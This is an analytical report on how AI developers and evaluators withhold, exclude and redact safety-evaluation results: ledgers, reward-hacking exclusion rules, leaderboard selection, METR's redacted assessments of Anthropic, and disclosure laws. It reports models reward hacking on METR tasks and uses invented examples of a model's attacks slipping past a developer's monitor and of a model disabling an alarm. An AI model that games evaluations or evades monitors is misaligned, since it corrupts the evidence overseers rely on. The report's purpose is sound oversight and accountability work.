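The last three rows of the ledger add up to the 34 valid results, and adding the 2 invalid and 4 unrun evaluations gives the original 40. If the rows did not add up, a reader would know that something was missing without seeing the results.

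Without the ledger, a reader would see 31 published results and have no reason to suspect that there were nine other evaluations. The ledger's totals show that about 9% of the valid results are missing entirely and another 12% are incomplete.

Readers can also use the totals to calculate the worst case for the missing results. If 2 of the 31 published results crossed a danger threshold, then between 2 and 5 of the 34 valid results did, depending on the three withheld ones. If the reader also distrusts the decision to declare two tests invalid, the range is 2 to 7 out of 36. If the developer instead claims that no evaluation crossed the threshold, readers know that they are taking its word for the three withheld results.

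The totals don't show how important each result is. One withheld result on biological weapons may matter more than all 27 that the developer published in full. A developer could also register dozens of easy tests to make the withheld share look small. Giving separate totals for each subject and each reason would help with both problems. A category narrow enough to contain only one test may reveal what that test was, but broad categories such as "cybersecurity" should usually be safe.

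The "invalid" row deserves suspicion because a developer could easily discard a bad result by calling the test invalid. Some invalid tests are normal, and OpenAI considers broken problems, such as those with wrong answer keys or missing files, common enough to be a standard risk. An exclusion is much harder to trust if the developer discovered that the test was broken only after seeing the score, so the log should record what the reviewers knew when they made the decision. The totals would also be wrong if someone ran a forty-first evaluation without registering it, and the only way to find out would be to check the log against other records.

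METR's time horizon page is an example of a partial ledger. METR warns readers not to treat it as a complete record, and in May 2026 it named three recent models without estimates (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5). Its policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, and it explains that evaluations take time and its capacity is limited. But readers cannot tell whether METR had not started evaluating GPT-5.5 or had obtained an estimate it could not stand behind. A full ledger would list the first case as "not run" and the second as "invalid".

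### How the exclusion rule changes the score

In the invented hacking test, the model passed 60 of 100 attempts and cheated in 15 of those. The team could count the cheating in three ways:

- as passes, for a rate of 60 out of 100, or 60%
- as failures, for a rate of 45 out of 100, or 45%
- not at all, for a rate of 45 out of the remaining 85, or 53%.

The registered threshold for further testing was 50%. On the same transcripts, the model crosses it under two of the rules and stays below it under the third. A developer that picked the rule after seeing these numbers could decide whether its model needed more testing.

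None of the rules is correct for every purpose. Counting cheats as failures assumes the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, so 45% is a lower bound on its honest ability. Dropping them assumes it would have passed those attempts about as often as the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it. Counting them as passes gives the upper bound, which is arguably the right score for a hacking test, because hackers do look for hidden files on other people's computers. The simplest solution is to publish the three raw numbers (100, 60 and 15) along with the registered rule, so readers can apply whichever rule suits their question.

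Any rule about cheating also depends on detecting it. METR runs each task six times and uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any new scores. If none of these methods flags a cheat, the run still counts as a pass. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends writing down the criteria for labeling a behavior, then comparing the labels with those of human reviewers on transcripts not used to develop the criteria. It also notes that reviewers need the full instructions the model received to tell a forbidden shortcut from a clever solution.

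*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint paper by the British and American government AI institutes, works through an example of reading logs to check the test rather than the model. The example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges.

Two of METR's evaluations show how much this can matter. METR added GPT-5.4 to its time horizon page in April 2026. According to OpenAI, the model's time horizon was roughly 13 hours if all its successes were counted. Human reviewers found that some of them came from reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Disqualifying those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI does not say whether METR dropped these runs or counted them as failures, though METR's standard method is to count them as failures.

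The choice of rule roughly doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4, but raised the one for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, from about 11.3 hours to over 270. Part of the explanation is how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a few of the longest tasks change from failures to passes, the crossing point can move a long way, sometimes beyond the length of any task in the test. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is within the reliable range.

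METR still assessed the model's risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks and would not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the cheating made METR more dependent on the developer's own numbers.

METR also thinks the wording of the task and the prompts may affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to log both.

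OpenAI sensibly recommends that evaluators show which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

### Picking the best of many tests

A developer can also exclude whole tests by running many and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 2 points (the typical size of the error due to chance). The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version will look about 3 points better than it is, even if no score is falsified. On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would presumably prefer the lowest score, which would be about 3 points too low and make the model look safer than it is.

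The best-known dispute over unpublished test results concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine a public ranking that companies advertise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

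To see how much private testing could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. In one place ten versions add about 100 points, and in another twenty versions add about 50. They disclosed that several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

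The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that they had helped Cohere test nine models of its own. They objected that the size of the simulated effect came from a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They calculated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new visitors voted on the winner. They also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

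The operators are right about the simulation, and right that fresh votes remove the luck. Their reply about overlapping margins of error is weaker, because two identical models should differ only by chance, and a company that publishes the higher score is taking advantage of that chance difference. Fresh votes also don't prevent a company from picking the version whose style appeals most to the site's visitors. LMArena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit of the site, which is reasonable as long as visitors' preferences are a good guide to quality.

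Simon Willison objected on his blog that the operators' first response, a social media post, did not address the main problem. He said companies could still submit dozens of models and withhold all but one of the scores, which hid useful information about how well they were doing at building models.

The operators did promise to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from September 2025 puts a similar label on any model tested anonymously before release and keeps it there until enough new votes come in. But companies still receive the results of these tests privately and may withdraw a model during testing, and the policy does not require anyone to publish how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at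 a time.

Most safety evaluations use a fixed set of questions and have no equivalent of fresh votes, so a score inflated by luck stays inflated unless somebody tests the chosen version again on new questions.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) explains why a reader who knows only the published score cannot easily correct for selection. The reader doesn't know how many hidden versions there were or how similar they are. Similar versions tend to be lucky on the same questions, so choosing the best of them raises the score less than choosing the best of unrelated ones. If the correlation between their scores is *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*).

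Finding the right correlation turns out to be tricky. Yang and Chen studied five versions of one small model on two tests, a large one of general knowledge and a much smaller one of mathematics. Across all the questions pooled together, the correlation was 0.90. But a ranking that gives both tests equal weight is more exposed to chance on the small test, where the versions differed more, and for that combined score the correlation was only 0.46. (It rose to 0.92 when they treated the choice of subjects in the knowledge test as random, instead of the choice of questions.) With a standard error of 2 points, the average gain from picking the best of several equally good versions would be:

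| Versions tested | Unrelated versions | Correlation of 0.46 | Correlation of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 27 | 4.0 points | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

Yang and Chen ask how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its model's published lead stopped being statistically convincing. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even without hidden selection, so selection was not the main problem there. It did matter for some of the other three leads, one of which would lose its statistical support if the company had tried three or more versions.

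They could not tell whether it had, because the public records contained no complete logs of private candidates. An evaluation log would give the number of versions directly, and an auditor could calculate the correlation from the scores on individual questions.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Public standards cover many of the fields in an evaluation log, but only for tests that the developer chooses to report. Consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request by the US standards agency NIST for comments on its own draft.

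The most detailed standard is STREAM, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, each worth a full point, half a point or nothing. Several of them concern exclusions:

- The report must give the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active.
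- It must give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.
- If the developer used only some of a test's questions, it must state how many the full test has and how it chose among them.
- It must state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set those thresholds before or after the test.
- It must describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

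STREAM does not penalize a developer for leaving out sensitive details if the developer gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party makes a statement about them for the report. This compromise is sensible because it lets the developer keep dangerous information from the public without being the only one to judge whether the omission was justified.

But nearly all the criteria apply to one evaluation at a time, and none covers how many others the developer ran. A developer could withhold its three worst results and still get full marks for the rest. McCaslin and colleagues were aware of selective reporting. They noted that some companies had tested several versions of a model to do well on general benchmarks, and warned that similar problems might arise with safety tests. A ledger would be a natural addition to a later version.

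The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (published by ISED, Canada's industry department), covers a wider range of evaluations in less detail. It starts from maximum transparency and asks evaluators to report the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It then lists what they may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous contents, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, and questions that later models might be trained on.

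ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they made and checked a dangerous dataset instead of publishing it, and perhaps add some artificial examples. It also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of any weakness to fix it.

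Like STREAM, the Canadian guidance does not call for a count of the tests left out, but its reasons for secrecy hardly justify refusing one. The number 3 in a row marked "withheld" reveals no dangerous data, attack technique or test question. The totals would show rivals how much testing a developer does before a release, but that drawback is small compared with what readers would gain.

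## Marking redactions and saying whether they matter

A ledger shows how many results a developer published with redactions, but it doesn't help readers interpret the redacted reports. To do that, readers need to know where the redactions are and whether someone who has read the full version thinks the conclusions depend on what was removed.

### Preparing the public version

An evaluator with the right to mark redactions could prepare a report for release like this:

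1. The evaluator finishes the full report, marks the evidence on which each conclusion depends, and stores a dated copy that nobody can edit.
2. The developer requests redactions one passage at a time, with a category and a reason for each.
3. The evaluator looks for a replacement, such as a range or a summary, that would protect the secret without leaving a hole.
4. The evaluator numbers every deletion and replacement and marks it at the place where it occurs.
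5. The evaluator enters each one in a redaction record.
6. Somebody who took no part in the redactions compares the public version with the stored copy, looking for unmarked changes and for conclusions that have lost their visible support.
7. The evaluator writes a redaction statement and puts it at the top of the report.

The first step is easy to skip, but it makes the evaluator more honest in the later ones. Once a developer has asked to remove a chart, the evaluator has a reason to decide that the chart was never very important. That is harder if the evaluator has already called the chart essential in its own draft.

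The comparison in step 6 requires both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic, for example, gave METR both versions of its 2025 report on sabotage risk to review (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Whoever makes the comparison should also check that the redacted text cannot be recovered from the file. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages, and reporters recovered the text by copying and pasting it.

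A mark in the text can be short, such as "[Redaction 2: security, one figure]". Its position shows the reader which argument is missing a number. If the report had only a general notice of redactions on the first page, the reader would have to suspect every argument equally.

Replacing a detail is usually better than deleting it. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic refers to unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, and METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally. Readers can therefore follow each model through the report and place it in time, but cannot connect it to an internal name that might leak elsewhere. Anthropic also redacted METR's detailed description of the data it had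 seen, which was replaced with a summary listing ten kinds of evidence, reproduced by thezvi.

Ranges need more care. In the invented hacking test, the model passed 45% of the attempts and the threshold for further testing was 50%. Publishing "40% to 49%" would hide the exact score and still show that the model was below the threshold. Publishing "40% to 60%" would hide whether it reached the threshold, which is what most readers want to know. The parties should set the ranges before anyone sees the score. Otherwise a developer could choose a wide range only when the score is worrying, truthfully reporting 45% as "below 50%" but 12% as "10% to 15%".

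Replacing a number with a range or a blank can also fail to hide it. If a report gives the total number of passes and the number for every group of tasks except one, anyone can find the missing number by subtraction. National statistics offices deal with this by suppressing a second number as well, and evaluators can do the same.

### The redaction record

A redaction record lists what the parties removed from a report, with the reason, the person who decided and the holder of the original. Two entries for the invented hacking test might look like this:

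| Field | Redaction 1 | Redaction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and length | Page 12, two sentences | Page 19, one figure |
| Contents | The software flaw that the model exploited | The share of the model's attacks that the developer's monitor missed |
| Category and reason | Security. Other companies have not fixed the flaw yet. | Security. Attackers could learn how weak the monitor is. |
| Replacement | "A known type of flaw in mail software" | "Between 10% and 20%" |
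| Decision | Head of security, April 2. The evaluator agreed. | Head of security, April 2. The evaluator wanted to publish the figure. |
| Does a conclusion depend on it? | No | Yes: that the monitor would catch most attacks |
| Holder of the original | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator and developer |
| Next review | When a fix is available | October 2 |

Redaction 2 is material because a conclusion depends on the missing figure. But the range still gives readers most of what they need, since a monitor that misses at most 20% of attacks does catch most of them. If the developer had insisted on a blank, readers would have had to trust the evaluator's conclusion without being able to check it.

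The developer and evaluator need the full record, and an auditor may need it later. The public can usually have a version that omits the names and describes the contents more vaguely.

Evaluators rarely publish anything like this, though METR came close after its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public report left out: details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

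That list is three lines long and reveals no secrets, so the usual objection that such descriptions are too risky or too much work didn't apply. It would have been more useful in the report than in a comment that most of the report's readers presumably never saw. It also gives no reasons for the redactions. OpenAI may not have wanted long extracts of its model's reasoning in public because rivals could train on them, but Sato's comment does not confirm this.

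American courts have required lists of withheld material for decades. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, but a side may withhold documents protected by legal privilege, such as letters to its lawyers. It must list these in a privilege log, which typically gives each document's date, author, recipients and general subject, and the privilege claimed. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the description must let the other side assess the claim without revealing the protected information. An evaluator could use the same standard to describe what it has withheld.

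The Vaughn index serves the same purpose in lawsuits for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had requested the government's evaluations of how its agencies managed their staff. Officials refused on broad grounds, and Vaughn had little basis for challenging them because only the government had read the documents. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court told the government to itemize what it was withholding and to connect each part to a specific legal exemption and a justification. The act now requires agencies to show how much they deleted and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion where technically feasible, unless the mark itself would do harm.

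A redaction record resembles a Vaughn index more than a privilege log, because it covers individual passages rather than whole documents. Unlike with either of those, no judge enforces it. A court can read the disputed material in private and order its release, and a party that keeps a careless log may lose the right to withhold the documents. A developer that gives a weak reason for a redaction in an AI evaluation faces consequences only if the contract imposes them or the evaluator's public complaint leads to them.

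### Qualified and unqualified statements

Few people will read a redaction record, so the evaluator also needs to say in a sentence or two whether the redactions matter. METR distinguishes between qualified and unqualified redaction statements, much as accountants do with opinions on a company's accounts. An accountant's opinion is unqualified if the accounts are fair in all material respects, and qualified if they are fair except for a problem the accountant names.

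METR wrote that, except where its Frontier Risk Report explicitly noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. METR was vouching that it knew what the companies had removed and that, where there was no note, readers could trust that the conclusions did not rest on hidden material.

METR acknowledged that the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims, and that it had neither qualified its statement nor marked these removals in the text. A hurried reader could easily misread "no important redactions" as "no redactions".

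A qualified statement about an invented company might read: "Company B removed two figures on how often its monitor failed. Our conclusion that the monitor would probably detect a rogue deployment depends on them. Section 4 describes the figures as far as we are allowed to, but we would have preferred to publish a range." Readers then know which conclusion to treat with caution and that the evaluator disagreed with the redaction.

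METR's unmarked removals may have been harmless. One test of whether a redaction matters is whether the evaluator would have reached the same conclusion, with the same confidence, without the redacted evidence. If METR already had strong grounds for a claim, one more vivid example would not have changed its conclusion.

But that test is about what the evaluator needed, and readers start with much less information. An anecdote that added nothing to METR's confidence could have been the most persuasive part of the report for someone who had seen none of the underlying data. Under a 1976 US Supreme Court ruling on securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. An evaluator could apply the same test to a reasonable reader of its report, who might be a regulator or a company deciding whether to buy the model.

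Small redactions can also add up. If a claim has ten supporting examples and the developer removes eight, each removal may look trivial, but the reader sees a much weaker case than the evaluator did. For the same reason, financial auditors have to consider small errors together as well as individually.

METR's wording is also somewhat ambiguous. In the statement, it ruled out further redactions that were "important" to its conclusions, but when describing its process, it said it had noted only redactions it considered "highly relevant". METR probably meant the same thing by both, though something can be important without being highly relevant. A standard definition would remove the ambiguity. METR called its threshold a subjective judgment and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what to disclose.

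Adding a count of the redactions would help a lot. If METR had written that the companies removed, say, 23 passages, and that it considered two of them important and had noted both, readers would have known how much minor detail was missing without learning what it was.

### METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

METR judged in the Frontier Risk Report that the unmarked redactions didn't matter. It could not say that about the redactions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5.

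The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research AI had done on its own. They conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. They also met often with the two employees they thought knew most about measuring the acceleration.

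METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information in it. Anthropic's right to redact is much narrower under the agreement for METR's embedded team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes that right as limited to areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the assessment had begun well before the embedded program and was separate from it, which helps to explain the difference.

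METR could still publish its overall conclusions. The estimated doubling in speed was relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that earlier pace. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae reported. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

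At the top of the public version, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Further down, a table of important evidence showed what the redactions allowed METR to discuss and what they did not. METR said that this table, or an explanation elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

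The table therefore works as a public redaction record for the material redactions, and the note at the top as a heavily qualified redaction statement. METR served readers better in this respect than it had in the spring, because they could see that the redactions affected central parts of the argument and had a guide to what was missing. METR also wrote that, in a small number of cases, Anthropic had not given it relevant information because Anthropic considered the information too sensitive.

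Even a clear account of what was redacted does not replace the missing evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. The public could not examine this evidence, reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere or draw its own conclusions. METR said people would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal given the stakes.

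The redacted evidence might strengthen or weaken the case for acceleration. thezvi reads METR as implying that the public argument is only the part it was allowed to present and that a stronger one exists. That may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative than most of what it could publish. But experts can interpret that evidence in several ways, so it might also have persuaded some readers that the acceleration was smaller than METR thought. METR's team disagreed about it, and most of them, but not all, estimated a doubling.

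### The dispute over the redactions

McCandlish defended the redactions on the day of publication, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could give rivals a roadmap. McCandlish said the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check and thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons. McCandlish also said that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast its research was moving.

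thezvi thought that Anthropic had used its redaction right aggressively and wanted fewer redactions, but would accept them if they were the price of getting the report at all. The blog also proposed a way around them. Congress should want to see the full report, and should follow a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, a journalist, and subpoena Anthropic.

The roadmap argument is strong for some of the evidence. A rival that learned which training methods had improved most, or which research tasks AI had taken over most successfully, would know where to put its effort.

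The case for redaction is weaker for measurements of speed. KSL reported that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, but competitors can't learn how to catch up with a company just from knowing how fast it is moving. A breakdown by research area would be more revealing, because it might show where the gains came from. Some of the detailed estimates could perhaps have been published as ranges.

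The hardest case is the evidence on bottlenecks, which thezvi says Anthropic redacted. Whether progress will soon run into a shortage of data or computing power is one of the most important questions for anyone worried about sudden acceleration. Competitors would also want to know this before spending billions on the same approach. A public report couldn't fully inform people worried about acceleration without also helping competitors.

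A subpoena would let Congress examine that evidence as well as METR, and Anthropic's rivals would not see it as long as Congress kept it confidential. Anthropic could also voluntarily show the full report to a government AI institute or a second evaluator. Neither option would make the evidence public, but McCandlish's objection is to informing competitors, which is not a reason to let only one outside organization assess the case.

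### Publishing a conclusion without its evidence

Anthropic and its critics could both describe the assessment accurately while emphasizing different things. McCandlish stressed METR's freedom to reach its own conclusions, while thezvi stressed the missing evidence. Both accounts could be accurate because an evaluator can have complete freedom over its conclusions but very little over the evidence.

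When an evaluator is free to publish its conclusions, a developer can't hide bad news. METR could announce that Anthropic's research had accelerated sharply while the company was preparing to go public, and Anthropic could not stop it. Publishing the evidence also lets other people check whether the evaluator is right.

Some of the assessment's conclusions have a lot of public evidence behind them, and others have hardly any. The claim that the pace of progress has roughly doubled has the most. It draws on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic system card, for Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Readers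 can object, as METR itself did, that the index favors tasks whose answers are easy to check, or that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline.

There is less evidence to examine for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making each employee faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers who remember only the twelvefold estimate, the most striking public number, will understand METR's reasoning less well than if they had never seen it.

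The public mostly has to rely on METR's account of the bottlenecks. METR said that its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders would therefore want to check its conclusion against those details, but they cannot. METR was right to say that it was not confident.

Redactions can distort a report even when its author is honest, because they tend to remove the most specific evidence. An evaluator can counteract this by stating, next to each conclusion, how much of its confidence comes from evidence the reader can see. For example, it could write, "The public evidence alone would make us think this somewhat likely, and the redacted evidence makes us fairly confident." This shows readers how much they are taking on trust without revealing the redacted contents.

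### How marking can fail

Sometimes the description of a redaction reveals what the redaction was meant to hide, which was a problem with some of Anthropic's redactions. If an evaluator writes "Redaction 6: how the model disabled the alarm in the developer's deployment software", an attacker learns that the alarm can be disabled and where to look. The length of a black bar can also help reveal a name if there are only a few possibilities.

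The usual remedy is to describe the redaction more generally, for example as "a weakness in the developer's security". Courts have gone further in extreme cases, letting American agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. This is called a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in a secret operation. An AI developer could claim the same need for secrecy about a test of a weapon whose feasibility is secret. If evaluators accept such claims, they should at least include the redaction in a total and show the full entry to a trusted third party. Otherwise, developers could use the exception to avoid marking redactions that don't need this secrecy.

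More often, a description is so general that readers learn almost nothing from it. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could advance other AI developers. This explains the motive, but the missing information could be a training method, a staffing figure or a forecast. METR's table made up for some of the vagueness by linking redactions to the evidence they affected. A reasonable minimum is that readers can tell what kind of information is missing and which conclusion it concerns.

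Judging whether a redaction matters is more awkward, because the person who decides may need the developer's goodwill, as METR did for the Frontier Risk Report. A reader commented below METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is probably true of most evaluators, but perhaps less so of METR, whose reputation is valuable to a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims.

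An evaluator in this position can be too generous without lying, by calling a borderline redaction unimportant when nobody outside can show that it was wrong. Marking the key evidence before the developer sees the draft makes this harder. So does having a colleague who is cleared to read the full report, but has no dealings with the developer, make the same judgments separately. If the two disagree about a redaction, the evaluator should treat it as material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the agreement for METR's embedded team also lets METR state publicly whether it considers a removal justified, which is a separate judgment from whether the removal is important.

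Readers can't learn from marked redactions about evidence that was never in the draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Yet the risk report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how employees used the model. Anthropic had summarized the results instead of writing them out and then redacting them, so there was nothing to mark. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying evidence.

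A developer could deliberately avoid visible redactions by drafting a report that never mentions what it would otherwise have to remove. METR tries to indicate where its reviews draw on nonpublic evidence, and developers could do the same in their risk reports. A label beside each important claim, such as "based on an internal survey that we have not published", would alert readers to missing evidence even if it had never appeared in a draft.

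## What the law requires developers to keep and to reveal

The law partly determines whether a developer may leave unfavorable evidence out of its own reports. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish some information about their safety tests. The laws differ most in what the government sees. The EU's regulator receives nearly everything, while the American state agencies receive little more than the public does.

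### Which developers and models the laws cover

*California SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

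New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this.

The state thresholds are based on computing power rather than ability, so a developer with more efficient training methods could build a leading model that falls below them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

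The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the act's requirements for such models. The code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the act, but is not bound by the code's specific promises about reports and records.

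### The rules side by side

All four regimes require a safety framework, a document that describes how the developer assesses and manages the most serious risks. They also require some account of the results for each new model. The EU column combines the act's requirements with the commitments in the code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
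| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| What the developer publishes | Its framework and, at release, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report | Summaries of its framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
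| What the government gets without asking | Summaries of assessments of risk from internal use, usually every three months | Same as California | Same as California, plus the redacted audit report | The full framework and model report |
| Permitted redactions | What is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Same as California | Same as California | In public, details that would weaken safeguards and sensitive commercial information; for the regulator, only what national security laws require |
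| Must the developer describe and justify redactions? | Yes, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | Yes, same wording | Yes, same wording | No |
| How long it keeps the unredacted version | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years; audit reports for as long as the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Evaluation records for 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Who may demand the unredacted version | The law names nobody | The law names nobody | The auditor | The EU's AI Office, which should already have it |
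| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's rule on redactions is stricter than many of the contracts between developers and evaluators. A developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document, keep the unredacted information for five years, and show that the redaction is "necessary" for one of the listed reasons. Commercial sensitivity alone is not one of them, so a developer redacting a commercially sensitive fact has to argue that it is a trade secret. The European code is looser because it lets a developer remove "sensitive commercial information" from the public summary without saying so.

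The state laws don't specify when the five years begin, though the natural reading is that they begin on the date of publication. The laws also don't clearly penalize a developer for destroying the unredacted text too soon. The penalties cover missing or noncompliant documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. An attorney general could perhaps argue that a document fails to comply if its unredacted original no longer exists.

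A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for breaching the act itself, but not for breaching the voluntary code.

### One alarming score under each law

Suppose that in January 2028 a large developer tests an unreleased model on 50 laboratory problems that someone would have to solve to make a biological weapon. Without safeguards, the model solves 31 (62%). Human experts average 40%, and the developer's framework treats anything above 50% as a sign of catastrophic risk. The developer then adds safeguards, and the model solves only one problem. It goes on sale in March.

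Between January and March, none of the four jurisdictions requires the developer to give the score to anyone. Under the state laws, a "critical safety incident" involves actual harm or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, so a worrying test score does not count as one.

In March, the developer has to publish a transparency report for California, which can be part of its system card. It has to summarize its assessment of biological risk and the results, and it could write the summary in several ways:

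- "Without safeguards, the model solved 62% of the problems. With safeguards, it solved 2%."
- "Without safeguards, the model solved [redacted for public safety: one test score] of the problems."
- "The model has advanced biological abilities, but our safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level."

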